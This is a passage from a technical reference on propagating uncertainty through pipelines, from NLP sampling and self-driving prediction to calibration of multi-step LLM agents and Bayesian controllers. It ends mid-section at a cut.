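Few samples are needed when the final answer is yes or no, even if the number of possible parses is enormous. Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan showed in 2001 that, under mild assumptions, the relative increase in error over exact calculation shrinks at least in inverse proportion to the number of samples. Most programs also need only a small change, because they already compute probabilities and can sample from them instead of choosing the most likely output.

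### Why lists lose variety in long chains

A list of the 50 best outputs tends to contain near-duplicates, so it can offer fewer distinct alternatives than 50 random samples. The parser in these experiments could reach the same parse by several routes, and its 50 best routes produced only about 25 different parses. On one set of test sentences, the role labeller considered about 25% more possible labellings when given 50 samples than when given the 50-best list.

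The problem grows with the number of stages, because the pipeline cuts the list back to its original length after each one. Suppose a pipeline keeps two candidates, and the first stage passes on A with a probability of 0.5 and B with 0.3. The second stage finds two equally likely ways to continue from A, at 0.25 each, and three from B, at 0.1 each. The pipeline keeps both continuations of A and drops all three from B. If the last stage depends mainly on whether A or B was right, it has only A to consider. With sampling, about 30% of the runs still start from B, however many stages follow.

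Lists also require much more computation when a stage needs several inputs. A stage that receives 50 candidates from each of three earlier stages has 125,000 combinations to try, whereas each sampling run gives it only one.

### Modest gains

Finkel and her co-authors drew 50 samples per sentence for role labelling and averaged the results of four repetitions. For entailment, they drew 25 samples and averaged seven repetitions. The role-labelling figures in the table are F1 scores out of 100.

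| Test | Single best | 50-best list | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role labelling, Wall Street Journal, core roles | 78.50 | 79.24 | 79.18 |
| Role labelling, Wall Street Journal, all roles | 76.58 | 77.16 | 77.31 |
| Role labelling, Brown corpus, core roles | 68.00 | 69.13 | 69.16 |
| Role labelling, Brown corpus, all roles | 63.38 | 64.69 | 64.64 |
| Textual entailment, accuracy (%) | 59.13 | not tested | 60.88 |

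These gains are modest. Sampling added about 0.7 points on newspaper text and about 1.2 on the Brown corpus, a collection of other writing. The 50-best list did equally well. In entailment, sampling got about 14 more of the 800 test pairs right, which is roughly how much either score could be expected to vary by chance with so few pairs.

A gain of one point was still respectable for the field, since the four best systems in a 2005 contest scored within a point of each other on the Brown sentences. The experiments also left some greedy steps in place. The role labeller could sample only from its own list of best labellings, and the entailment system kept only its best alignment between the two passages.

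A better way of passing on uncertainty can't supply information that the parser never had. Finkel and colleagues cite a related role labeller that scored 91.2 with hand-checked parses and 80.0 with automatic ones. Sampling produced a gain equal to little more than a tenth of that 11.2-point gap, so most of the loss probably came from parsing errors that the parser's probabilities did not reflect.

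The gains were larger on the Brown corpus, probably because the parser had learned from Wall Street Journal text and its best parse was less often right elsewhere. Bunescu (2008), in *Learning with Probabilistic Features for Improved Pipeline Models*, also found larger gains when the earlier stage was less accurate, but used another method. The earlier stage passes on the probability of each small piece of its output, such as "this word is a noun", instead of samples, and the next stage weights its evidence by these probabilities. When the earlier stage labelled 96% of words correctly, the parser that used its probabilities improved only from 88.51% to 88.70%. A program that looked for mentions of people used probabilities from the less accurate parser, and its score rose from 74.38 to 76.78.

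Even this method needed shortcuts. Some of the parser's rules use the word classes of four words at once, and 46 classes give about 4.5 million combinations for each pair of words. Bunescu therefore treated the classes of different words as independent and ignored the unlikely ones.

### From perception to planning

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) argues that every component of a self-driving car should accept uncertainty as input and pass on its own. It cites a fatal crash in which a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and the mistake carried through to motion planning.

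Their main illustration is a hypothetical intersection. An oncoming car is about to turn across the path of the self-driving car, but the perception component fails to detect that the oncoming car is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. If perception passes on only its best classification, the prediction component receives no sign that the car will turn. If perception passes on probabilities, prediction can still calculate a chance of a turn even when perception makes the same mistake about the indicator, and the planner can slow the self-driving car.

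McAllister and colleagues knew of no work at the time that had passed uncertainty from perception into traffic prediction. The uncertainty could be passed as samples, but drawing enough of them in real time was difficult. It could also be passed as a map of the road showing the probability that each spot is occupied. Each object's contribution to the map would be proportional to the probability that it exists and spread over its possible positions.

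Shah and colleagues tested the idea in simulation in February 2026 by comparing two programs that predict the movements of other road users. *Trajectron++* receives each object's position and motion. *HAICU* has the same basic design but also receives the probabilities that the object is a car, a pedestrian and so on. Both programs predict several possible paths, each with a probability and a spread. The planner keeps the car out of a zone around each predicted position, and the zone is larger when the spread is wider.

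HAICU predicted paths more accurately than Trajectron++ when both were trained and tested on a dataset that includes class probabilities. The best of HAICU's five sampled paths was off by an average of 0.63 metres at three seconds, compared with 0.72 metres for Trajectron++, and by 5.00 metres at eight seconds, compared with 5.62 metres.

They then ran the planner on the challenge scenarios of *nuPlan*, a driving benchmark, in *closed loop*, meaning that the simulated car's earlier choices affect the situations it faces later and other vehicles react to it. A simple baseline predicted that everyone would keep the same speed and direction. The table shows the results for eight-second predictions. The log penalty is higher when a predictor gives a low probability to what happens.

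| | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path error (metres) | 4.71 | 5.70 | 3.87 |
| Log penalty | 3.29 | 1.95 | 1,720 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Progress relative to an expert driver | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision (seconds) | 1.19 | 2.52 | 1.69 |
| Overall driving score (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The planner drove best when it used HAICU's predictions, even though HAICU's predicted paths were the least accurate. Shah and colleagues attribute this to HAICU's better calibration, and conclude that the quality of the whole predicted distribution matters more to this kind of planner than the accuracy of the best path.

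The evidence for this is mixed. HAICU and Trajectron++ had the same expected calibration error on nuPlan, so HAICU's advantage there appears only in the log penalty, which also rewards informative predictions. The constant-speed baseline had by far the worst log penalty but still drove much better than Trajectron++. nuPlan supplies no class probabilities, so HAICU received none from perception during these drives. HAICU's lead must therefore come from something it learned in training, and the experiment doesn't measure how passing on class uncertainty affects a planner on the road.

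A second experiment tested miscalibration more directly by multiplying the predicted spread (the covariance) by factors from 1/4 to 5 before the planner received it. With HAICU, the driving score was 0.73 at the original spread, 0.77 at a third of it and 0.64 at five times it. Reducing the spread to a quarter let the car make more progress (0.70 instead of 0.60) but cut the time to collision from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. These results suggest that HAICU overstates its uncertainty and makes the planner too cautious, though the standard errors are about 0.04, so the gain from 0.73 to 0.77 could be chance. With Trajectron++, no rescaling raised the score above 0.58; correcting the spread can't help much if the predicted paths are in the wrong places.

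### The same uncertainty, used in different ways

The planner's method can matter as much as the information it receives. In *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 encounters between two vehicles at a crossing. Their pipeline estimates the probabilities that the other vehicle will go straight, turn left or turn right, predicts a path and its uncertainty for each, and calculates the chance of a collision. It then marks out a safe area of road for the planner to stay in.

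This pipeline had no collisions, though with only 100 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. A planner that assumed constant speed and ignored uncertainty crashed in 36% of trials. A third planner received the same intent probabilities and path predictions as the first, but had to keep a minimum distance that grew with the uncertainty. When that distance exceeded the width of the lane, the planner found no permissible path and repeated its last command. It crashed in 10% of trials.

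Xu and colleagues also changed parts of their own pipeline. Collisions rose to 5% when the pipeline left out the error in the vehicles' measured positions, to 9% when it predicted paths at constant speed, and to 29% when it received a randomly chosen intent as if it were certain. The random intent was wrong two times out of three. This last test measures the harm of false certainty, but it doesn't show what would happen if the pipeline received only the most likely intent.

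The pipeline's decision stage uses only the most likely intent, much like a greedy chain. If one manoeuvre has a probability of 50% and another has 45%, it plans for the first. Close probabilities also widen the estimated spread of the other vehicle's position, which makes the safe area smaller. This safeguard was enough in the simulations, but it accounts only indirectly for the 45% chance of a different manoeuvre.

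*Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that lost information in a similar way, in which a simulated drone flew through gates. For each image, the perception network passed 32 samples of its description to five control networks, which together produced 160 suggested commands. The drone passed 19.77 gates on average, compared with 17.67 for a version that didn't include uncertainty about the perception network's weights, a difference the paper describes as not significant.

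Arnez and colleagues suspect that the way they combined the suggested commands was part of the problem. When two gates were in view, the commands formed two clusters, one for each gate. The drone followed the average of all the commands, which may suit neither gate. They propose picking one of the clusters instead.

### Language-model systems

Systems built from language models usually pass on uncertainty through signals such as a confidence score, a checker's verdict or a sentence containing "probably", which are less precise than a probability distribution. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens to such signals and classifies them by who or what uses them. A signal can stay within a single request to a model (level P1), go to another component of the system (P2), or reach people and organisations outside it (P3).

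Their example is an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. Someone asks whether they can approve a laptop for a contractor under the travel budget. The system finds passages about employees but little about contractors. This low coverage is a P2 signal, which can trigger another search. The model's token probabilities as it drafts an answer are a P1 signal, which becomes P2 if the system uses it to decide whether to send the draft to a human reviewer. P3 includes a warning to the user that the policy coverage looks incomplete, and a log entry that auditors later use to judge whether the assistant can handle questions about contractors.

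At P2, the survey finds several ways a system can use an uncertainty signal. The system may carry the signal from step to step, or use it to choose the next step, for example by sending a question to a larger model when a small one has low confidence. It may translate the signal for another component, as in debates where each model attaches a confidence to its message. It may also save the signal for later runs, for instance to remove unreliable examples from future training data.

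Xia and colleagues argue that when a signal passes between stages, its meaning is often lost before its number becomes wrong. Suppose a checker gives the laptop answer a score of 90%, meaning that the answer very probably agrees with the passages found. If those passages don't cover contractors, the answer can agree with them and still be wrong. A later stage that treats the 90% as the chance that the answer is right will be overconfident, even though the score is accurate for what it measures. Xia and colleagues recommend attaching a statement to each signal of what it measures and which decisions it can support.

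That advice is hard to follow in practice because a single number passes easily between components but leaves out most of this context, while a richer report needs a receiver built to read it. The survey also finds no general theory of when a signal stays calibrated after other components combine or translate it. Most research still concerns signals within one request. Lin and colleagues likewise note that the usual methods, such as asking a model for its confidence or comparing several of its answers, score a single generation and leave out tool calls and earlier steps.

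Sampling the whole chain is possible here too, and some systems already sample several lines of reasoning and combine their answers, weighted by confidence. But it has limits that the text-analysis pipelines of 2006 did not have. Twenty-five runs of a long agent task take about 25 times as much compute as one, and an agent can't book 25 flights to compare the outcomes. The samples also measure how often a model would write something, which may differ from the probability that it is true.

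### Does end-to-end training make reports unnecessary?

A developer could avoid all these choices by training a single end-to-end network, which would learn what to carry forward, including any uncertainty that affects the action. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* points out that a perception module that outputs only a box and a class label omits context that could improve the driving decision. Separate training can also waste effort. McAllister and colleagues note that a perception system trained alone may be optimized as much for the outlines of clouds as for the vehicle ahead.

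There is a strong case against passing on only a narrow report, such as a box and a label. The box and label are computed from the network's internal numbers and add no information to them, so an ideal planner with access to those numbers could do at least as well. Joint training also lets later stages influence earlier ones, whereas sampling only carries uncertainty forward. Finkel and colleagues wanted a role labeller's difficulties with a parse to lower the probability of that parse, but their sampling method could not do this.

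Most driving systems still use intermediate results. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), many influential "end-to-end" systems still build maps of occupied space, lists of objects or similar structures, and learn to produce them in joint training with the planner. *MOJITO* (2026) finds that most of these systems still compress perception into a compact summary before planning. Such a summary can lose uncertainty, just as a label can. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists planning under uncertainty as an open problem.

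A network's internal numbers are also hard for people to use. Xu and colleagues object that engineers can't inspect the safety margins of an end-to-end driving system. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that modular designs make faults easier to trace and let developers replace one part without replacing the others. Learning to drive from the final outcome alone takes a lot of data, so McAllister and colleagues suggest training the components separately first, then together, while requiring each to produce an output that people can read.

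End-to-end training therefore suits a single developer who controls every stage, has plenty of data on outcomes and knows the losses in advance. Prescribing is different because a hospital may buy the record reader from one company and the prescribing software from another, the losses change with the drug, and a doctor may make the final choice. The hospital, the companies and the doctor can't use a probability that stays inside someone else's network.

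## Why reliable stages do not add up to a reliable chain

A hospital that gets a calibrated probability from every stage still has to work out how likely the whole chain is to succeed. The usual shortcut is to multiply the probabilities. If one program reads a handwritten drug name correctly 90% of the time and a second looks up the patient's allergy correctly 90% of the time, multiplying gives an 81% chance that both steps are right. For 20 steps at 95% each, it gives 36%.

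Multiplying the stages' success probabilities gives the probability that the whole chain succeeds if the stages succeed or fail independently. Calibration doesn't make them independent, because it concerns only how well each stage's reports match that stage's own outcomes.

### Two steps and one coin

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem using two steps that depend on the same fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a report of 50% for each is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the reports gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The true chance is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

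For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact chance depends on the correlation ρ between their successes:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two stages each succeed with probability 0.9 and their successes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. The hospital's two programs might be positively correlated if both work from the same scan, because a blurred page would mislead both. They could be negatively correlated if they share a time limit and careful reading leaves too little time for the lookup.

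If we don't know how often two programs fail together, their individual success rates only set limits on how often both succeed. If each succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed at most 90% of the time, when they always fail together, and at least 80% of the time, when they never do. In a longer chain, the chance that any step fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates. So if each of 20 steps fails 1% of the time, all 20 succeed at least 80% of the time.

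In chains of three or more steps, knowing each step's success rate and the correlation between every pair of steps is not enough to determine how often the whole chain succeeds. Suppose steps one and two each succeed half the time, independently. If step three succeeds whenever the first two both succeed or both fail, and fails otherwise, all three succeed together a quarter of the time. If step three instead succeeds exactly when one of the first two succeeds and the other fails, the three never succeed together. Every pair of steps is uncorrelated in both cases, and each step succeeds half the time, so the product of the three success rates is one eighth in both.

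### The exact rule for longer chains

The chance R that all n steps succeed is a product of conditional rates:

R = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here qₖ is the success rate of step k among runs in which every earlier step succeeded. For the hospital's correlated programs, q₁ is 0.9 and q₂ is 0.855/0.9 = 0.95. The shortcut uses 0.9 for the second program, its success rate over all runs, including those in which the first program failed.

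Lin and colleagues' Proposition 2 gives the size of the shortcut's error. Replacing the overall rates p with the conditional rates q, one step at a time, turns the shortcut's product into the exact one. Adding up the changes gives:

R − p₁p₂…pₙ = sum over k from 2 to n of (q₁…qₖ₋₁) × (qₖ − pₖ) × (pₖ₊₁…pₙ)

The factors around each gap qₖ − pₖ are at most 1, so the total error can't exceed the sum of the gaps:

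|R − p₁p₂…pₙ| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + … + |qₙ − pₙ|

Each gap depends on a correlation ρₖ, this time between success at step k and success at all the earlier steps. If Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that the first k − 1 steps all succeed, then:

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁)

For the hospital's programs, the gap is 0.5 × 0.3 × √(0.1/0.9) = 0.05, so the error is at most 0.05. The actual error is 0.045.

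A developer can estimate these quantities from past runs with labelled steps, but this becomes harder as chains grow. With conditional rates of 90%, only about 122 of 1,000 runs are still free of errors after 20 steps. The last factor in the formula is 1/3 when 90% of runs are still free of errors and 3 when only 10% are, so the same correlation has nine times the effect late in a long run. In a 20-step example with rates of 90%, a correlation of about 0.13 at every step raises the bound above 1, which makes it useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

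### What counts as a failed step

These formulas assume that one failed step ruins the run. They fit best when each step has its own goal, so that someone can judge the step without knowing how the run ends.

Many agents can recover from a failed step. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it and open the right one, although it can't take back an email sent to the wrong recipient. If an agent can recover, the chance that the task succeeds may be well above the chance that every step succeeds, so even the exact rule can give too low a figure for the task.

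Under a different definition, a step succeeds only if the goal is still reachable after it. An agent that repairs its mistake therefore has no failed step, and the run succeeds exactly when every step does. In the coin example where one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the goal was never reachable, so step one always fails and a report of 50% for it is no longer calibrated.

Multiplying can still give the wrong answer under this definition, although Lin and colleagues conclude that the definition removes the problem. In the other coin example, where both steps succeed on heads, the new definition leaves the labels unchanged. Reports of 50% are still calibrated, but their product is 25% when the true chance is 50%. Under the new definition, a hopeless run stays hopeless, so the last step's label already gives the run's outcome, and multiplying counts earlier failures again.

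The new labels are also hard to obtain because they depend on whether the goal is still reachable. This usually cannot be observed during the run, and estimating it is nearly the same task as predicting whether the run will succeed.

### Where the overconfidence comes from

An agent's early mistakes tend to cause later ones, so the outcomes of its steps should be positively correlated. Failures then cluster in fewer runs, which leaves more runs with no failures. Multiplying the steps' true success rates therefore underestimates how often the whole chain succeeds. If multiplying the agent's confidence scores gives an overestimate, this correlation can't be the reason, and the scores need checking.

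Lin and colleagues separate the two effects:

product of scores − true chance = (product of scores − product of true rates) − (true chance − product of true rates)

Suppose two steps each succeed 80% of the time, their successes have a correlation of 0.5, and a model reports 95% confidence in each. Multiplying the reported scores gives a 0.90 chance that both steps succeed, but the true chance is 0.72. Multiplying the true rates would give 0.64, so the inflated scores raise the estimate by 0.26, while ignoring the correlation lowers it by 0.08, for a net overestimate of 0.18. Calibrating each step would remove the inflation from individual scores, but their product could still be off on average if the scores rise and fall together.

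Lin and colleagues measured both effects on chains of four unrelated questions, drawn from either school mathematics problems or trivia questions. The model answered each chain either in one conversation or in separate ones, giving four conditions of 150 chains each. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single steps and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains scored by multiplication.

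Errors were positively correlated only on the mathematics questions in a shared conversation. That correlation was small (0.089) and could be a chance result among four tests. In that condition, inflated scores raised the product of the scores by about 0.47, while dependence offset only 0.05 of this. A formula fitted to past chains removed most of the error using the same scores, without accounting for dependence. For short chains like these, correcting each step's confidence matters much more than modelling how the steps are related.

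### Dependence over 50 steps

When questions are unrelated, an error on one has few ways to cause an error on another, so Lin and colleagues also tested agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. The simulation includes an expert program that can plan the rest of a task from any point, and a step counted as correct if it didn't lengthen that plan. The agents attempted most of the 134 tasks several times, so the researchers could separate the effect of earlier errors from the difficulty of the task.

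The measured dependence between steps varies a great deal with the definition of a successful step. For an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation within the same task between a step's success and having no earlier failures was 0.035. It rose to 0.395 under a stricter label that required progress at every step. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation rose from 0.021, which could be chance, to 0.265 under the stricter label.

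Even the weak correlation has a noticeable effect over a long run. For the Qwen agent, multiplying the step rates predicted a 49% chance of 20 correct steps in a row, but the actual rate was 62%. For 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual rate was 27%. Both errors were in the expected direction and within the bound. The bound was 0.23 at 20 steps, but at 50 steps it was 0.76, too loose to be of much use.

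In ALFWorld, the agents often recovered from their first error but still failed the task. The expert's remaining plan returned to its earlier length in about 60% of the affected runs, yet only 10% of these runs succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent on repairs. That is plausible, but harder tasks would also produce more errors and more failures. The first error came on average about a third of the way through the affected runs for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. At that step, both agents reported more than 84% confidence in the action.

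### Checking forecasts during a run

A pipeline can ask the agent after each step how likely the whole run is to succeed, instead of multiplying its confidence in the individual steps. *Whole-run calibration* means that, at every step, each forecast matches how often runs with that forecast succeed. For example, of the runs given a 70% chance of success after step five, 70% succeed. Calibrated confidence in individual steps doesn't guarantee whole-run calibration.

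Lin and colleagues propose a measure called *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error*, or TC-ECE. An evaluator records a forecast at several checkpoints in each run, pairs each forecast with the run's final outcome, and sorts the pairs into bins by forecast:

TC-ECE = sum over bins of (share of checkpoints in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average forecast in the bin|

The measure needs only final outcomes, so nobody has to label steps or assume that one failure ruins a run. But forecasts that are too low early in a run can cancel out ones that are too high later.

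This happened when an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each. Its forecasts were on average 17 percentage points too low after the first step and 32 points too high after the sixth. Recalibrating all the forecasts together cut the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late errors almost unchanged.

Every agent tested was overconfident in its later steps. On ALFWorld, Qwen's forecasts were 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama's were 30 points too high early and 83 points too high late. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen2.5-32B, but its calibration error (TC-ECE) was twice as high, at 0.248.

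A run that has already taken many steps is more likely to fail, because successful runs tend to finish early. The Qwen agent averaged 16 steps with a 97% success rate on the easiest type of ALFWorld task, and 46 steps with a 14% success rate on the hardest. Lin and colleagues therefore compared the agents' forecasts with a simple formula that predicts success from the step number alone. The ranking scores in the table compare checkpoints from successful and failed runs.

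| Forecast | HotpotQA, Qwen: TC-ECE | Ranking score | ALFWorld, Qwen: TC-ECE | Ranking score | ALFWorld, Llama: TC-ECE | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.125 | 0.59 | 0.209 | 0.53 | 0.650 | 0.29 |
| Stated, then recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.59 | 0.008 | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.63 | 0.193 | 0.73 | 0.093 | 0.66 |
| Step number only | 0.046 | 0.56 | 0.021 | 0.76 | 0.009 | 0.77 |

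On ALFWorld, the step number predicted success better than the stated forecasts did, on both measures and for both agents. Llama's forecasts ranked the checkpoints worse than chance, so a monitor would have done better ignoring them. Recalibration turned them into a nearly constant forecast of the average success rate, which is calibrated but can't identify the runs likely to fail.

This comparison favours the step number in two ways. Its formula was fitted to outcomes on the same task, unlike the agents' forecasts. The scores also count checkpoints instead of runs, so a failed run of 50 steps weighs more than a successful run of 16. Llama succeeded in 32% of its runs, but only 11% of the checkpoints came from those runs.

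The result also depends on the task. On HotpotQA, the differences between Qwen's forecasts and the step number were too uncertain to show which was better on either measure. For Gemini, the step number ranked no better than chance, and the stated forecasts ranked better. A team can't know in advance whether an agent's forecasts add anything to a step counter, but it can find out with little effort from finished runs.

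### Estimating inherited uncertainty

Several methods try to capture the uncertainty that a step inherits from earlier ones. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, compute an uncertainty U for each step from its token probabilities. They multiply it by a weight W, which is larger when the agent seems to have lost its way, and combine the N steps:

uncertainty of the run = √(average over the N steps of (W × U)²)

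The weights depend on two distances that a language model computes: how far the agent's steps have drifted from the question, and how poorly the latest search result fits the action that produced it. A statistical model uses these distances to estimate whether the agent is on track, somewhat off track or far off track. People have to label steps by hand to train the statistical model.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, SAUP reached a ranking score of 0.78 with Llama 3 70B. The best score from a single-step method was 0.61, and averaging the squared uncertainties without weights gave 0.63. But with GPT-4o on HotpotQA, SAUP scored 0.778 and an unweighted average scored 0.785. The hand labels don't always improve the score either. Using the distances directly as weights, with no labels, scored 0.81 with Llama 3 70B on StrategyQA, higher than the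 trained version.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, use entropy to split the uncertainty of each step:

uncertainty of a step = uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are known + information that the earlier decisions give about the step

Suppose a booking agent is equally likely to choose either of two dates and then picks the only flight on that date. Once the date is fixed, the flight is certain, so a method that scores this step alone gives it an uncertainty of zero. Before the date is fixed, there is one bit of uncertainty about the flight, all of it from the choice of date.

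Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require exploring every possible sequence of decisions. UProp instead samples ten decisions at each step, continues from one of them, and repeats this for ten complete runs. It estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the sampled decisions at earlier steps differ from the chosen ones. For a five-step task, this requires generating 500 decisions instead of five.

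Averaged over five models, UProp's ranking score was 0.77 on Linux computer tasks (0.75 for the next-best method) and 0.63 on StrategyQA (0.59). After the first few steps, most of the uncertainty was usually inherited from earlier steps, and leaving out this inherited part lowered the ranking scores on the Linux tasks by 0.04 to 0.07. Like other sampling methods, UProp misses errors that the agent makes every time, and it suits only tasks that are safe to repeat.

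Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, handle systems in which several agents pass messages to each other. For each agent, u is the chance that it makes an error of its own, estimated from its stated confidence or its token probabilities. Each message it receives has a chance r of being wrong. The agent also reports, from 0 to 1, how far it accepted the message, which gives a. The chance that the agent's output is wrong is then:

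1 − (1 − u) × product over incoming messages of (1 − a × r)

If every agent fully accepts the previous message, the formula reduces to multiplying the stages' reliabilities. Lowering the acceptance value accounts for agents that catch mistakes. The formula still assumes that an agent's own errors are independent of those it inherits.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, agents must work out how many of 36 penguins are still sunbathing after a third swim away and another third enter a cave. A planner correctly answers 12, but a critic reads "another third" as a third of the remaining 24, which leaves 16, and the later agents follow the critic.

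| Agent | Own uncertainty (u) | Acceptance of previous message (a) | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.15 | none received | 0.15 |
| Critic | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Refiner | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Solver | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The solver's own uncertainty of 10% gives no hint of trouble, but the formula puts the chance of error at 74%.

The method raised the ranking score for final answers by a median of about 7% across three question sets and several arrangements of four agents, though it lowered the score in a few settings. For a chain of Qwen3-8B agents answering medical questions, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.84 with token probabilities and from 0.60 to 0.79 with stated confidence.

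The acceptance reports help predict whether an agent will repeat an error it receives. When a message was wrong, the receiving agent repeated the error in 5% of cases with the lowest acceptance and 97% of cases with the highest. But assuming full acceptance everywhere lowered the ranking scores by only 0.003 to 0.044, so most of the gain comes from including the earlier agents' uncertainty.

Agreement between agents also can't lower the formula's estimated chance of error. Each accepted message raises the estimate or leaves it unchanged, even if three agents reached the same answer by different routes. The formula is therefore better suited to chains, where each agent builds on the previous one, than to groups that check each other's work.

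PropUQ-MAS adds little computing time because it needs only one run. On the medical questions, it took 1.3 seconds per question with token probabilities, compared with 1.1 seconds without the method. UProp took 11.3 seconds and had a lower ranking score, 0.65. No official code for UProp was available, so Liu and colleagues wrote their own version, and the gap in ranking scores may partly reflect their implementation.

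The published tests of these three methods mainly measure how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. SAUP and UProp produce scores instead of probabilities, and PropUQ-MAS produces a probability only as accurate as the self-reports it uses, so a prescriber with a 10% threshold would need to recalibrate any of them on finished runs. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA data, recalibrating the agent's stated forecasts on 25 finished runs improved their TC-ECE in about three quarters of repeated trials, and using 200 runs almost always improved it. A single correction for all steps left the late overconfidence in place, so the prescriber should also check the errors separately for early and late steps.

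## A controller that treats model outputs as evidence

Recalibration on finished runs corrects one signal at a time, but an agent system usually has several signals to combine. Combining them is the job of the *controller*, the part of the system that decides which model or tool to call next, and when to act, stop or hand over to a person. In May 2026, Papamarkou and colleagues argued that Bayesian reasoning belongs in the controller. In their view, the language models can stay unchanged as long as the controller keeps a belief about the task, updates it by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the lowest expected loss.

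The proposal leaves the language models unchanged partly for practical reasons. A fully Bayesian language model would average its predictions over a posterior for all its weights, which takes too much computation. It would also still give probabilities for the next token, while the controller needs the probability that the task will succeed. Language models update as Bayesians in some settings but not in others, and the proposal doesn't require them to.

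### The belief and its update

The paper's main example is the code-writing assistant from the start of this reference. The controller's belief is the probability that the current draft would pass all its tests, given every message so far. A message can be a draft, a retrieved example or a warning from the safety checker.

For each source, the controller has an *observation model*, which gives the probability of a message if the code would pass and if it would fail. The update is Bayes' rule with an added exponent α, the source's reliability weight:

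odds of a pass after the message = odds before × (P(message | pass) / P(message | fail))^α

The controller gives the message full weight when α = 1 and ignores it when α = 0. In the earlier example, a safety warning lowered the probability of a pass from 60% to 23%. Setting the exponent α to 1/2 raises the likelihood ratio for that warning from 0.2 to about 0.45, so the probability falls only to 40%.

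Because nobody can list the probability of every text a model might write, Papamarkou and colleagues suggest using past tasks with known results to fit a second, simpler model that predicts a pass or a fail from the message. Dividing its predictions by the starting probabilities gives the ratio needed for the update.

### When another call is worth its cost

The controller should call another tool only if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the price of the call. Suppose that delivering a function that fails has a loss of 100, and having a programmer write it instead has a loss of 30. A reviewing model approves 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones. (These numbers are invented.)

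If the safety checker gave no warning, the draft has a 73% probability of passing. Delivering it has an expected loss of 27, slightly lower than handing the task to the programmer. If the controller calls the reviewer first, it delivers the draft after an approval, which raises the probability to 89%, and hands the task to the programmer after a rejection, which lowers it to 28%. Calling the reviewer therefore reduces the expected loss by about 11, to 16.

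If there was a warning, the probability is 23% and the job goes to the programmer. An approval from the review would raise it only to 47%, which is still too low to deliver, so the same review is now worth nothing. A workflow that always runs the review still spends resources on it.

This calculation covers only the next call. Two independent approvals after a warning would raise the probability to 73%, enough to change the decision, so a pair of reviews has a value of about 0.8 per function even though a single review has none. An exact controller would have to compare all possible sequences of calls. Papamarkou and colleagues accept that this is often infeasible and recommend one-step approximations or learned estimates.

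### Using messages from a badly calibrated model

Suppose the reviewer writes "95% sure this passes" about 80% of the good code drafts and 40% of the bad ones. The controller can treat this sentence as evidence without taking the 95% at face value. Because the sentence is twice as common for good drafts, it raises the probability that a draft is good from 60% to 75%. If the reviewer wrote the same sentence about every draft, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 60%.

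Recalibration would also turn the 95% into 75%, but the ratio is more useful when the base rate changes. On a harder project where only 20% of drafts pass, the same 95% report should raise the probability to 33%, and a controller that still read it as 75% would be badly wrong. The 33% estimate holds only if the reviewer's error rates stay the same on the new project, and harder code may well change them.

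A résumé-screening experiment shows how much the base rate can matter. In *Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents for Cost-Aware Sequential Decision-Making*, Danial Amin (2026) asked five language models how probable each résumé would be for a candidate at each of four quality levels. The controller combined the median answer with the known share of candidates at each level, and could order a $150 phone screen. Over 1,000 résumés, mistakes and screens cost $562,000, compared with $698,000 for a majority vote of the five models. When the controller assumed that all four levels were equally common, the cost rose to $794,000.

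This experiment is weak evidence about real hiring because GPT-4o wrote the résumés from randomly generated profiles and a random rule produced the phone-screen results. The likelihoods also came from prompting the models instead of from outcome data.

### Counting the same evidence three times

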